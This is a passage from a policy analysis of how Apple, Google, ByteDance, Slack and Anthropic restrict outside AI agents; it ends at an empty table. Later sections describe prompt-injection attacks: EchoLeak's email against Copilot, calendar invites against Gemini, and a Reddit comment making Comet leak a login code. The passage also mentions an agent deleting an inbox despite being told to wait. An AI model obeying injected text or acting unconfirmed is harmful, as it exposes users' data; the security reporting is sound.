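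The comparison with browser engines on the iPhone is useful but probably too pessimistic. A company that brings its own engine to the iPhone has to maintain a separate browser for Europe, and its users may hardly notice the difference. ChatGPT and Claude already run on Android, and operating other apps is among the most valuable things an assistant can do. Their makers would have to add support for the new features and pass certification, which is less work than maintaining a separate browser, for a larger reward. *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (Sood, 2026) gives the example of a user who makes ChatGPT her preferred assistant and calls it by voice. But a small developer may well decide that a certificate valid in one region costs too much, so Gruber's prediction could come true for the firms the Commission wants to help.

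Google could also comply by withdrawing Gemini's deep integration from the EU. In Daring Fireball's *The European Commission Ruled Months Ago That Google’s Integration of Gemini* (2026), Gruber observes that the Commission can enforce only equal treatment, and that withdrawal is the easiest way to provide it. (The headline goes too far, because the Commission had issued only preliminary findings by then, and specification proceedings do not decide whether a company has broken the law.) Apple has similarly kept its new Siri off European iPhones. Withdrawal would hurt Google more than withholding a minor feature would, since about 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android phones and Google wants them to use Gemini. Still, nothing in the order clearly forbids withdrawal, which would leave Europeans with neither a better Gemini nor a real competitor.

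ITIF (2026), a technology think tank in Washington, argued in its comments on the draft that the measures would discourage innovation across Android, might make phones work worse and amounted to "public utility regulation". The concern about innovation has some merit, because Google earns less from inventing a function if it has to share it for free on the day it launches. But Google would still profit from having the better model and from selling more phones and services, and outside developers would have more reason to invent their own functions. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

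Performance concerns are easier to address. Several assistants listening, running models and working in the background can drain a battery, but the Commission does not require more than a device can already sustain, and Google may set limits that apply equally to its own services.

On the day of the decision, ITIF (2026) added that lawmakers should debate such access openly instead of leaving it to a broad reading of existing law, and warned that Washington might respond with trade measures. Wolters Kluwer's *All for one and one for none*, a commentary on the draft, similarly questions whether the Commission should use the Digital Markets Act to address AI directly. But Article 6(7) applies to an operating system's features regardless of the kind of service that would use them, and its exception explicitly mentions virtual assistants. The rule therefore fits an assistant that needs a phone's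 microphone at least as well as it fits a smartwatch.

### Google's appeal

Alphabet and Google Ireland asked the EU's General Court on 28 September 2026 to annul the decision in full or in part, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Google announced the challenge the next day, along with one against a separate decision that requires it to share search data. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that Google's grounds are weaker privacy safeguards and security risks for European users. Much of the press coverage was about the search case, as is the warning in the headline of Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026).

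The court may have to decide how broadly to interpret "integrity". Google could cite the Commission's change of course and argue that if privacy and security justify certification for screen automation, they also justify it for a live microphone. The Commission would then have to explain why it treated the two differently. It published 32 pages of measures when it adopted the decision, but a week later it still had not published its full reasoning. Digital Policy Alert had recorded no further step in the case by 2 December.

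An appeal to the General Court does not suspend a decision unless the court orders a suspension. Google therefore still has to publish its draft conditions for outside assistants by 1 February 2027, probably long before the court rules.

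## Siri AI: Apple's proposed intermediary and its absence from EU iPhones

Five weeks before the Commission told Google to open Android, Apple avoided a similar duty on the iPhone by keeping its new assistant out of the European Union. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), published on 8 June, announced that Siri AI, a rebuilt version of Siri, would not come to iPhones and iPads there. Apple had offered to give other assistants access through an intermediary that it would control and had not yet built.

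### A transition period or an exemption

Siri AI indexes a user's messages and other data to answer questions about them. Apple argued that if it launched Siri AI in the EU, the law would immediately entitle any outside assistant to read this data and control other apps. Apple had proposed to launch Siri AI first and introduce the intermediary, called the Trusted System Agent, over the following 18 months, but the Commission refused.

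Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier answered that nothing in the Digital Markets Act prohibits new products and that the decision was Apple's alone. *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* quotes him as saying that Apple had simply asked for an exemption of at least 18 months, which was "not an option" because other assistants would not have had an equal chance.

Apple and the Commission were describing the same proposal. The law did not ban Siri AI, but it required Apple to share what Siri AI uses, and Apple had not finished building a way to do so. Apple's plan would have given Siri AI a long head start while people formed habits that are hard to change.

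They also disagree about how seriously Apple negotiated. Gruber (2026) quotes a Financial Times report that Apple first proposed the intermediary in November 2025 and wanted assurances before building it. A Commission official told the newspaper that Apple had offered only a general concept. Gruber replies that Apple sent a team with engineers to Brussels, and that the Commission in effect told it to build the system first and find out later whether it complied. He trusts Apple more because it spoke on the record, but so did Regnier. Neither side has published the proposal, so outsiders can't tell how detailed it was.

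Apple had good reason to want an answer from the Commission before spending up to two years on a system for one region. Developers quoted in *No Siri AI in EU* (2026) were unsympathetic, because Apple treats them the same way. When a developer asks whether Apple would approve an idea for an app, Apple tells them to build it and submit it. The Digital Markets Act does let a gatekeeper ask the Commission to examine measures it intends to take, but the Commission may decline.

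### How the intermediary would work

Apple has not published a technical design for its proposed intermediary. It describes the intermediary most fully in its 13 May 2026 comments to the Commission on the draft Android measures, where it recommends a "trusted OS agent" that would stand between outside assistants and the phone.

The developer Kyle Howells, quoted in *No Siri AI in EU*, gives an example that helps to show the difference. A user asks her assistant to find the place where her friend said they should go swimming, and to give her directions. If ChatGPT had direct access, it would search her messages, work out which place the friend meant and open a map. With the intermediary, the task might go like this:

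1. ChatGPT asks the intermediary, in ordinary language, where the friend suggested swimming.
2. The intermediary checks the request and decides which data it needs.
3. It searches the messages itself and returns only the name of the place.
4. ChatGPT asks for directions, and the intermediary opens the map. For a more sensitive action, such as a purchase, it could first ask the user to confirm.

ChatGPT would never have access to the messages or the map app. Apple says outside assistants could still open and appear on screen in the same ways as its own. Their developers would also have less to build, because the intermediary would turn a request in ordinary language into the right actions.

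### What the intermediary could and could not stop

The intermediary would be most useful against assistants that take more data than they need. A dishonest assistant could not copy a user's whole message history to answer one question. If a prompt injection told an honest assistant to send all the user's photos to a stranger, the intermediary could block the request or require the user's approval first. It could also keep sensitive screens, such as a banking app's, out of reach.

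The intermediary would have no control over information after releasing it. The name of the swimming spot would go to OpenAI's servers, and an assistant could learn much about a person's life by asking hundreds of narrow questions unless the intermediary limited them. The intermediary would also have trouble detecting harmful requests that look normal. If a hijacked assistant asked it to send the groceries to the user's sister at a new address, only the user would know that her sister had not moved.

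A prompt injection could hijack the intermediary too, if it uses a language model to read messages from strangers. Apple itself cites a 2026 competition, reported by Dziemian and colleagues, in which attackers succeeded against all 13 leading models tested. An attack that worked on the intermediary could affect every assistant that depends on it.

Howells's main objection is that the intermediary would do the part of the task that requires intelligence. If it finds the right information in 90% of searches, and a task needs three separate searches, even a perfect outside assistant would complete only about 73% of such tasks (0.9³). If Siri AI searched the data directly and succeeded in 97% of searches, it would complete about 91% of the tasks. Users would conclude that Siri AI was the better assistant, although the difference came from Apple's intermediary.

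Apple's software would also read every request a competing assistant made for data or actions on the phone. Apple could design the software so that the company never received these requests, for example by processing them on the phone. But Apple would still decide which requests to refuse, and a ChatGPT user who got no answer would probably blame ChatGPT rather than Apple.

### Apple's case for keeping control

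In its May submission, Apple argues that the draft Android measures relied too heavily on consent screens. It cites a survey of 205 people by Wu and colleagues, in which 90% gave AI agents more access than they should have and nobody chose appropriate permissions for every type of data. When an agent wrongly described data as required, 78.2% agreed to share it. The draft would also have let developers word their own requests for consent, which makes deception easier. A user who consents also exposes her friends' messages, as Facebook users did with their friends' data.

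This is good evidence that a consent screen is not enough. But people are unlikely to judge Siri AI's access any better, and the intermediary would also ask users to confirm some actions. A request to approve one message to one person is easier to judge than a permanent permission to send messages, and a phone can make such requests with or without an intermediary. The final Android decision also no longer relies on consent alone for the restricted features, because it allows certification.

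Apple next argues that only the operating system can enforce limits across the whole phone. Apple is right, because a hijacked assistant can't be trusted to restrain itself, while the operating system controls which data and functions the assistant can reach. The sandbox already works this way. But Apple doesn't have to write the limits it enforces. iOS could apply a public rule, such as a ban on opening banking apps, to both ChatGPT and Siri AI.

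The Commission's draft would have let Google require vetting of outside developers only if an independent body did it and vetted Google's own software too. Apple calls this a "false equivalence", arguing that the platform's owner is responsible for the whole system and continuously audits its own components. But if Apple already audits Siri AI continuously, an outside test should add little work. Apple also warns that nobody would clearly be accountable if an approved app did harm. The law can settle that in advance, as European payment rules do by making the bank refund the customer first.

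Apple also argues that outside developers lack its incentive to protect users, since many of them profit from attention and data. It cites two studies as evidence. A Mozilla study found discrepancies between the privacy labels and privacy policies of about 80% of the popular Google Play apps it examined, and Khandelwal and colleagues found inconsistent labels for 60% of about 100,000 apps on Google Play and Apple's App Store. Many developers do describe their data practices badly, but these apps were in stores run by Google and Apple, so the studies also suggest that a platform's incentive may not achieve much.

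Apple has a strong reason to keep its users safe, but much less reason to make a competitor's assistant work well. Incentives also differ among the outside companies that make assistants. One funded by subscriptions has less to gain from selling data than one funded by advertising. Checking each company individually would account for these differences, but Apple treats them all alike in its argument.

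### Siri AI on the Mac

Europeans can use Siri AI on Macs, even though the Mac is more open than the iPhone or iPad and already lets outside software get broad access to files and other apps if the user allows it. *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* gives this as a reason to doubt Apple's security argument. The Commission has designated the iPhone's and iPad's operating systems under the Digital Markets Act, but not the Mac's. Apple is therefore withholding Siri AI from the devices where it would have to share the assistant's functions.

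The other reading is that this access is riskier on a phone. More people own one, they carry it everywhere, and it often receives the codes that protect their bank accounts. Mac users have long been able to install powerful software, while iPhone users may have chosen the phone because its apps can do less. Apple can accept the Mac's openness without wanting to extend it to the iPhone.

But many people have the same messages and photos on both devices, so the difference in risk is one of degree. That difference would justify stricter conditions on the iPhone, such as fewer functions or separate approval for each app, but not refusing all direct access while Apple's own assistant has it.

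Some iPhone apps can already reach the same kinds of data in a cruder way. *No Siri AI in EU* points out that a user can give an email app with AI features the login to her mail account, which lets the app communicate directly with the mail server. Like a shared bank password, the login gives the app more power than it needs. Permission to search the emails stored on her phone would be narrower.

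### How far security explains Apple's position

The risk Apple describes is well documented, but it is not limited to outside assistants. Two of the vulnerabilities in its submission were in Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Vertex AI, both made by companies that own operating systems. Apple also cites an agent called OpenClaw that deleted a Meta director's entire inbox after she told it to wait for confirmation. Siri AI needs safeguards against the same kinds of failure.

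Apple has not said that Siri AI would have to use the intermediary, and its objection to equal vetting suggests it would not. Apple could also have tried milder measures, such as certifying outside assistants, as Google now may, or opening a few functions at a time. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) suggests launching Siri AI in Europe without some of its features, as Google does with Gemini. That would reduce what Apple has to share, because equal treatment covers only the functions Siri AI uses.

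The timing is weak evidence of a pretext. Outside assistants never had this access on the iPhone, so Apple did not take it away when its own product arrived. Apple also proposed the intermediary about seven months before it announced Siri AI, and it has not offered to admit anyone for a fee. But in June it told the French site Numerama that none of its engineers were working on opening Siri AI to competitors. Apple may have been responding sensibly to regulatory uncertainty, or it may have expected political pressure to solve the problem.

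Security is a convincing reason for Apple to want some check on outside assistants. It does not explain why Siri AI should be exempt from that check, and it only partly explains the proposed 18 months. Building the intermediary takes time, but Apple could have waited to launch Siri AI until the intermediary was ready.

### Making the intermediary neutral

The most effective change would be to make Siri AI use the same intermediary as outside agents. If the intermediary were slow or refused reasonable requests, Apple's users would suffer too, and Apple would have a reason to fix it. Apple's unused interfaces for outside browser engines are a discouraging precedent, because Apple does not depend on them.

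Apple could also publish the intermediary's rules. Developers would need to know which data it never releases, which actions require confirmation and why it has refused a request.

An outside auditor could then run the same thousand tasks through Siri AI and several other assistants, and compare how many tasks each completed, how long they took and how often the user had to confirm something. The auditor would also have to test the intermediary against attacks, because a filter that treated every assistant equally could still be unsafe.

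Even with these measures, Apple's model would still limit outside assistants. To remove that limit, the intermediary would have to give them more than a finished answer when the user agrees. For example, it could share the one conversation in which the friend mentioned swimming and let ChatGPT work out the place. This would expose more data than Apple's design, but far less than giving ChatGPT access to every message.

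### The cost of withholding Siri AI

iPhone users in the EU can't use Siri AI, and neither can Apple Watch owners there, because the watch version needs an iPhone with Siri AI. Developers in the EU can't test their apps with it on these devices, even if they sell to customers elsewhere. One developer complains in *No Siri AI in EU* that he can't easily tell whether an app idea duplicates something Siri AI already does.

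Outside assistants gain little from Siri AI's absence. They no longer face a better-connected Siri on European iPhones, but they still can't search messages or operate other apps there. Apple loses some goodwill and perhaps some sales by withholding the product, but few people may switch phones over it. Some of the anger has been aimed at the Commission, where officials reported hundreds of emails from consumers and several death threats.

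The Commission's refusal makes sense if a head start would have done lasting damage to competition or if Apple might not have kept its promise. But in the Android order, the Commission accepted a delay under its own supervision and did not require Google to withdraw Gemini in the meantime. A similar order for the iPhone, with binding deadlines, would give Apple time to build the access and assure competitors that they would get it. Apple may not want such an order, since its May submission on the draft Android measures said it was "not prepared to make those trade-offs for iOS".

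### After the July talks

Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, discussed the dispute by video on 30 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). The Financial Times, which broke the news on 1 July, reported that the talks covered how Apple could launch Siri AI without being fined.

Little became public over the summer. In October, van Genabith (2026) reported in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* that the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman considered a delay of about five months the best case and saw the delay as a way to put pressure on the Commission. When Apple presented new products on 13 October, it said in a footnote that it was working constructively with the EU to find a way forward. Schwuchow (2026) reported in *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU* that Apple is not selling its new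 HomeView, a tablet with a speaker, in the EU either.

On 2 November, mobiFlip reported that another journalist had heard at an Apple event that the outlook was better than the footnote suggested. mobiFlip guessed that Siri AI would reach the EU in spring 2027. Apple had still not announced a date, and neither side had said whether outside assistants would get direct access or have to go through the intermediary.

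## Blocks imposed by private terms: ByteDance's phone agent, Slack and coding agents

Apple, Google and Meta have had to defend their limits on outside agents to European regulators. Most companies face no such scrutiny when they change their terms or servers to shut an agent out, and the agent may stop working within days, before any authority has examined the reason. Companies in China and the United States have in this way blocked an agent built into a phone, search tools for workplace messages, and agents that run on another company's AI model.

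### The Doubao phone

On 1 December 2025, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, announced a phone with its assistant Doubao built into the operating system, as TechNode (2025) reported. The phone maker ZTE produced it as the Nubia M153. The first 30,000 units sold out in a day, according to *一句话调动十几个App，手机厂商抢夺AI时代的“调度权”* (李, 2026).

Sacks (2026) explains in *China's Agentic AI Controversy* that Doubao could operate other companies' apps because ZTE gave it an Android permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which lets software produce taps that an app can't distinguish from a person's. As with Comet, a model on the developer's servers used a screenshot to choose each step. Doubao was an in-house agent on the phone but an outside agent in WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app.

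By 4 December, WeChat was logging out people who used it through Doubao, and two banking apps had reportedly blocked the agent, according to *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025). Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app, and several other Alibaba apps then reportedly refused logins from the phone (Pandaily, *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch*, 2025). 李 cites an industry count in which 8 of 23 leading apps had restrictions.

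On 6 December, ByteDance stopped Doubao from operating financial apps, according to 杨 (2026), in *授权分野、制度围栏，AI手机走到十字路口*. It also restricted the agent's use in games and in collecting rewards that apps give users, according to Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025). The apps won these concessions five days after the announcement. By comparison, Amazon took four months to get an injunction against Perplexity, and the courts then suspended the injunction.

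### Reasons for the blocks

The banks had the strongest security reason. A bank that can't tell an agent's taps from a customer's may also miss malware that controls the customer's phone. Sacks describes a widely shared video in which a user found a bank balance visible on other devices signed in to Doubao. An industry expert said that ByteDance neither stored the screen images on its servers nor trained models on them. But a balance that appears on a shared tablet is still a privacy leak, even if no attacker is involved.

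An agent that plays a game for its owner cheats the other players, and one that collects bonuses all day costs the app's operator money. Restricting these uses is reasonable, but it doesn't make the phone's owner safer.

Pradeep Varakantham, a computer scientist at SMU in Singapore, pointed out that the app developers also had advertising income to protect. But he was surprised that ZTE had granted such powerful access without their consent.

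WeChat denied taking any specific action and said the phone may have triggered existing security controls, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026). That is plausible, since such controls react automatically to unusual behavior. But automatic controls don't explain why Tencent explicitly refused the agent ten months later, after having plenty of time to study it.

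Other assistants worked the same way as Doubao. Sacks summarizes a Chinese study of six phones whose agents operated apps through Android's accessibility service, which some of the phones left on after finishing a task. Weeks before the Doubao phone appeared, WeChat users reported that Tencent seemed to be stopping Huawei's assistant from starting calls. Tencent therefore may not have singled out ByteDance, although this doesn't show whether it was worried about security or about assistants in general.

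### 151 refusals

ByteDance released a consumer version of the assistant in September 2026 and began asking app developers for permission. Its Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP) lets developers refuse all automated operation or only some of it. They can separately forbid screenshots, simulated input or changes to content, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择* (2026). They can also set different rules for different pages, so a shop could let Doubao fill a cart but block it from the payment page.

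For the first 30 days, Doubao operated only the phone's own apps, ByteDance's apps and outside apps that had agreed. ByteDance then published a list of 151 apps that had refused. Four companies accounted for three quarters of the refusals: Tencent (65), Alibaba (23), the video company Kuaishou (14) and the delivery company Meituan (11).

The list doesn't include reasons. Banks and multiplayer games have obvious reasons to refuse, but security is a weaker explanation for the refusals by AI apps such as DeepSeek, Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. These apps hold private conversations that an agent could expose, but their makers may also want to keep a competitor from collecting their models' answers or becoming the app users open first.

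Refusals can also give ByteDance's own services a greater advantage. If Doubao can't open Taobao, it can still send a shopper to the store inside Douyin, ByteDance's video app. Sacks reports a proposal to treat agents as gatekeepers under China's competition law and forbid this kind of steering.

Even a published list leaves some blocks unexplained. On 24 September, owners of the new phone reported that Tencent's game *Honor of Kings* was logging them out. Doubao said it had not operated any Tencent game, and Yicai Global reported that the cause was unconfirmed. If the phone itself triggered the logouts, rather than its agent, people who played by hand also lost access.

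### Apps that prefer their own agents

Another new phone, from the AI company StepFun, offers a partial test of the security explanation. It went on sale on 13 October with more than 100 connected apps, according to 母 (2026), *150多款App拒绝“豆包手机”，智能体争夺超级应用，从抢流量转向谈合作*. Its agent mostly avoids screen automation and uses structured connections such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for an app to list functions that an agent may call.

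This removes much of the danger that critics saw in Doubao, but StepFun's first partners did not include Taobao, WeChat or ByteDance's own Douyin. ByteDance was therefore asking other companies for access that its own app had not given StepFun. Slow negotiations may be part of the reason these apps were missing, but 母 found that many platforms objected mainly to losing customers' attention to an agent for only a small service fee.

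Alipay, the payment app affiliated with Alibaba, refused Doubao but works with StepFun. StepFun's agent passes a request to Alipay's own agent, Abao, which can recommend a product, order it and pay without the user opening Alipay. This arrangement lets Alipay apply its own fraud checks and keep control of the transaction. It would satisfy both a company worried about theft and one worried about losing customers, so we can't infer from it which concern mattered more.

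Alibaba also has its own agent, Qwen. In February 2026, two months after Alibaba's apps blocked the Doubao phone, the company began a large promotion that let people order milk tea by asking Qwen for it, the Global Times reported. The timing is weak evidence of a pretext, because Alibaba was probably developing the feature already and Qwen did not need to imitate taps in another company's app.

### China's rules after the dispute

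Chinese authorities did not visibly intervene at first. TechNode quoted a source who denied reports that regulators had summoned ByteDance. But a security guideline the same month introduced "dual authorization", under which an agent needs permission from both the user and the app. 杨 adds that the agent must identify itself and work through standard interfaces.

In April 2026 the Guangzhou Internet Court applied similar reasoning and issued an order much like a preliminary injunction, in what 杨 describes as the first unfair competition case about an AI agent. The court took a view closer to Amazon's than the American appeals court did four months later, although the American judges were interpreting a law against hacking.

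Three Chinese government bodies issued national guidelines on agents on 8 May, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). In Sinocism's translation, the guidelines call for faster work on standards for connecting agents to apps. In August, China's payment industry association introduced a voluntary pact on agents, and work began on a mandatory national standard.

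Preinstalled agents will face checks too. According to 李, Honor had finished testing its own screen automation by September but was waiting for regulatory approval to turn it on. In November, 人民网's *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体，要“持证上岗”了* (2026) reported that preinstalled agents would need certification. Unlike Google's certification scheme in Europe, this requirement covers in-house agents.

ByteDance's protocol is hard to reconcile with dual authorization, because Doubao could gradually start operating apps that had not replied within 30 days. 杨 objects that this makes thousands of developers do the work of refusing. Amazon's Buy for Me put the same burden on small shops. But if every app had to agree first, small developers might never get around to it, and agents would work only with the largest companies' apps. Zheng Senwen, an engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, defends the protocol in 央视新闻's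 *AI手机一句话办事 为何被各大应用说“不”？* (2026), arguing that nobody can negotiate separately with millions of apps. An agent could reasonably treat silence as permission for low-risk actions, such as opening a page, but not for making purchases or sending messages.

### Slack's limits on stored messages

The outside tools that lost access to Slack, a workplace messaging service owned by Salesforce, had used its API with the employer's permission rather than imitating a user's taps. In May 2025, Salesforce changed the API's terms to forbid bulk exports of messages and long-term copies or indexes, according to National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025). The new terms also restricted the use of messages in large language models. *Slack API Terms Update Restricts Data Exports and LLM Usage* (Allen, 2025) describes this restriction as a ban on training.

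The change hurt Glean, whose product searches a company's files, emails and chats together. Such a tool usually copies and indexes the text in advance. When an employee asks about a contract, it can then compare a Slack message with the signed document and rank the results. Without a stored copy, it has to send each question to Slack and work with whatever Slack's search returns. Salesforce provides a Real-Time Search API for this. Like Apple's proposed intermediary, the API makes a competing product depend on the platform's ability to find the right information.

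Salesforce said it was "reinforcing safeguards" on how outside apps store, use and share Slack data, as Cyprus Mail (2025) reported. It does not appear to have published an incident or test that led to the change, but outside copies do create risks. A message deleted in Slack may survive in the copy, and an employee removed from a private channel may still find its contents there if the copy's permissions are out of date. A thief who breaks into the search company could take years of messages at once.

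Salesforce could have set milder terms, such as requiring outside companies to delete messages promptly, copy Slack's permissions and pass a security audit. Employers could then have decided whether a better search tool was worth the remaining risk, since the messages concerned their own business. Glean told customers that the new terms were "hampering your ability to use your data".

In October 2025, Slack (2025) clarified that the limits on distributed apps do not cover custom apps that a company builds for itself. This distinction has a security basis, because an internal copy stays with the company whose messages it contains. But it also means the limits fall mainly on firms that sell software to many employers, including Salesforce's competitors. Search companies get the same terms regardless of their security records.

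Salesforce sells its own AI search and assistants for Slack, which can use messages already on its servers. Customers who only want to search Slack may be safer using these tools, because no second company holds their data, but Slack's search alone is less useful to customers who want to search everything at once. UC Today's *Salesforce Reportedly Blocks Rivals From Using Slack Data* warns that the terms could push customers toward Salesforce's AI and disrupt the archives that some firms must keep for legal reasons. No competition authority appears to have acted on the terms.

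### When the platform is a model

OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, runs on the user's computer but normally relies on another company's model to choose its actions. That company is then the platform, and it often makes a competing agent. Anthropic makes Claude Code, for example, and Google makes the coding platform Antigravity.

Outside software can reach a model through a customer's API key or subscription. With an API key, the customer pays for the amount of text the model processes, while a subscription has a fixed monthly price and includes a usage allowance that suppliers intend mainly for their own apps. Some outside agents signed in with subscriptions and did the same work much more cheaply.

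The clearest case of a competitive restriction came in June 2025, when Anthropic sharply reduced the coding tool Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said the main reason was reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes him as saying "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned limited computing capacity. But The American Bazaar reported that other coding tools, including Cursor and GitHub Copilot, seemed to have direct access to Anthropic's newest models, so capacity alone does not explain why Anthropic reduced Windsurf's access.

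Anthropic openly gave a commercial reason for the restriction, so it was not using a pretext. But it acted on an unconfirmed deal for OpenAI to buy Windsurf. Van Klinken (2025) pointed out in *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* that Windsurf was still independent as far as the public knew. The purchase fell through the next month. Meanwhile, Windsurf's users could still run one of the same Claude models in the same software with their own API keys, so the restriction did nothing for their safety.

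In February 2026, Google restricted Antigravity users who had connected OpenClaw to their accounts, alleging malicious use that had overwhelmed the service for others, according to VentureBeat. Some users said they had lost access to their Google accounts, which for many people would include email. On 27 February, Google reinstated everyone it had restricted for using outside tools. It kept the ban on those tools, named Claude Code among them and directed users to paid API keys, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported. The quick reinstatement suggests that Google did not regard most of these customers as attackers.

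### Anthropic's changing terms

Anthropic also gave capacity as its reason for restricting outside agents in 2026, but it changed the terms repeatedly.

| Date in 2026 | Use of a Claude subscription with outside agent software |
|---|---|
| January | Anthropic's servers start rejecting subscription logins from other products |
| February | Written terms forbid such logins |
| 4 April | OpenClaw users must pay for extra usage or use an API key |
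| May | Anthropic announces a separate monthly credit for outside tools, starting 15 June |
| 15 June | Anthropic pauses the plan, and outside use still draws on subscription limits |
| 7 October | Some plans add monthly credits for use with an API key |

The January and February rules appear in the documentation of Moltis, an outside agent that does not support Claude subscriptions. OpenClaw users could evidently still use their Claude subscriptions until April. Anthropic then offered affected subscribers a one-time credit equal to a month's fee, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that some users' costs could rise up to 50 times. OpenClaw's creator called the cutoff a betrayal of open-source developers, but he had joined OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, in February.

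In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw*, an analyst who used the agent heavily put the new cost at $25 to $50 a day. That is $750 to $1,500 in a 30-day month, for work that a $100 or $200 subscription had covered.

These numbers make the cost argument credible. Suppose a $200 plan allows up to $1,000 of computing a month. Ordinary subscribers use $100, while people whose agents run all day use the full allowance. The supplier loses money once more than about 11% of subscribers run such agents. But Claude Code can also run for hours, so the loss depends on how much computing an agent uses, regardless of who made it. Lowering everyone's allowance would control the cost without favoring Anthropic's own agent, though it would also affect ordinary subscribers who sometimes need a lot of computing.

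The plan announced in May was partly neutral in this sense. Zed, which makes a code editor, said the separate credit would also cover "claude -p", Anthropic's own command for running Claude from other programs. This fits a distinction between automated work and a person typing. But the credit would also have applied to someone using Claude Code inside Zed's editor. The same agent could then be billed differently depending on whose interface it ran in, which is hard to justify by computing costs.

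Anthropic paused the plan on the day it was due to start. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) confirms that use through third-party apps still counts against the ordinary subscription. The pause suggests that Anthropic could handle at least some of this load, much as Meta's free month suggested that WhatsApp could, although Anthropic may have gained capacity since April. Neither Anthropic nor Google appears to have published figures comparing the computing power used by outside agents with that used by its own.

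One of Anthropic's rules has a better security justification. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* forbids outside developers from collecting or storing customers' Claude logins, or offering a Claude login in their own products. A stolen login could expose a customer's account. Users may still sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code on another company's platform if they use Anthropic's own login process. This arrangement protects logins without keeping Claude Code off other platforms, but it does not help someone who wants a different agent.

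OpenAI used these restrictions as an opportunity to win customers. It offered new business customers two free months of its coding agent, Codex, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Anthropic had set its limits to control costs, and Axios expects every supplier to move away from unlimited use eventually.

### Where the users went

A fast private block can reduce a risk before anyone is hurt. ByteDance's removal of financial apps from its phone agent was probably the safest outcome available in December 2025, since customers could still open their banking apps by hand. The later move toward permission and structured connections should also make Chinese phone agents safer. But people whose favorite apps refuse every outside agent may turn to phones that leave the accessibility service running, or use the apps' own agents.

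Slack's customers can build internal tools that keep copies of messages. A bank with a strong security team may do this more safely than an outside search company, but a small firm may do it less safely or give up.

OpenClaw users who switched to API keys probably improved their security a little, because they can cancel a key separately and limit what it spends. Switching didn't change the agent's access to their files and email or fix the flaws that researchers have found in OpenClaw. Higher prices give users a reason to choose a cheaper model, which may be easier to trick with a prompt injection. Some of Anthropic's critics said they were switching to Codex, but neither Anthropic nor Google appears to have published how many people bought a key, changed models or stopped using an outside agent.

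## Are in-house agents safer? Security tests and the steering of users

A platform that blocks outside agents usually leaves its users with the platform's own agent, so the restriction makes them safer only if that agent is safer than the ones it blocks. Researchers have found serious flaws in both in-house and outside agents. In controlled tests, the risk varies widely with the model behind an agent and with what the agent is allowed to do, and models from companies that own large platforms have not proved safer than others.

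### Flaws in agents on the market

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an in-house agent in Microsoft's office software, can read an employee's email and files. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal this data by sending the employee a single email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that the email contained a prompt injection phrased as an ordinary business request. When the employee later asked Copilot about her work, it read the email along with internal documents and put confidential details into its answer in a form that the software automatically sent to the attacker, without her clicking on anything. The attack also got past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection.

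Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed it in May 2025 and knew of no attack on a customer. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar Copilot flaw from February 2024 that could be exploited only if the employee clicked a link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, and six months later Aim had an attack that needed no click.

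Google's agent was vulnerable too. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Gemini's web and phone apps and Google Assistant through calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. To trigger an attack, the user only had to ask Gemini an ordinary question, such as what meetings she had. In 14 demonstrations on their own accounts, the researchers deleted calendar events, extracted emails, located the user, streamed video of her and opened the windows of her home. They rated 73% of the threats they analyzed as high to critical, on a scale they adapted from the car industry. They told Google in February 2025, and by late June it had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection. The researchers estimated that such defenses would reduce the risk to between very low and medium.

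Perplexity's Comet is the best-known case among outside agents. Brave used a Reddit comment to make Comet's assistant fetch a one-time login code from the user's Gmail and post it where the attacker could read it, according to Beebom's *Perplexity’s Comet AI Browser Can Be Hijacked Through Malicious Instructions*. Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity attempted a fix two days later. But Brave found that the flaw was still not fully fixed when it published its findings on 20 August, according to ToolsLib.

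OpenClaw's worst known flaw was an ordinary programming error. An attacker could take control of a user's agent within milliseconds of her opening a malicious web page, then run commands on her computer. The security firm DepthFirst found the error, and OpenClaw released a corrected version in late January 2026, days before the flaw became public, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. The university knew of no confirmed widespread attacks.

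| Agent | Found by | What an attacker could reach | Severity | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
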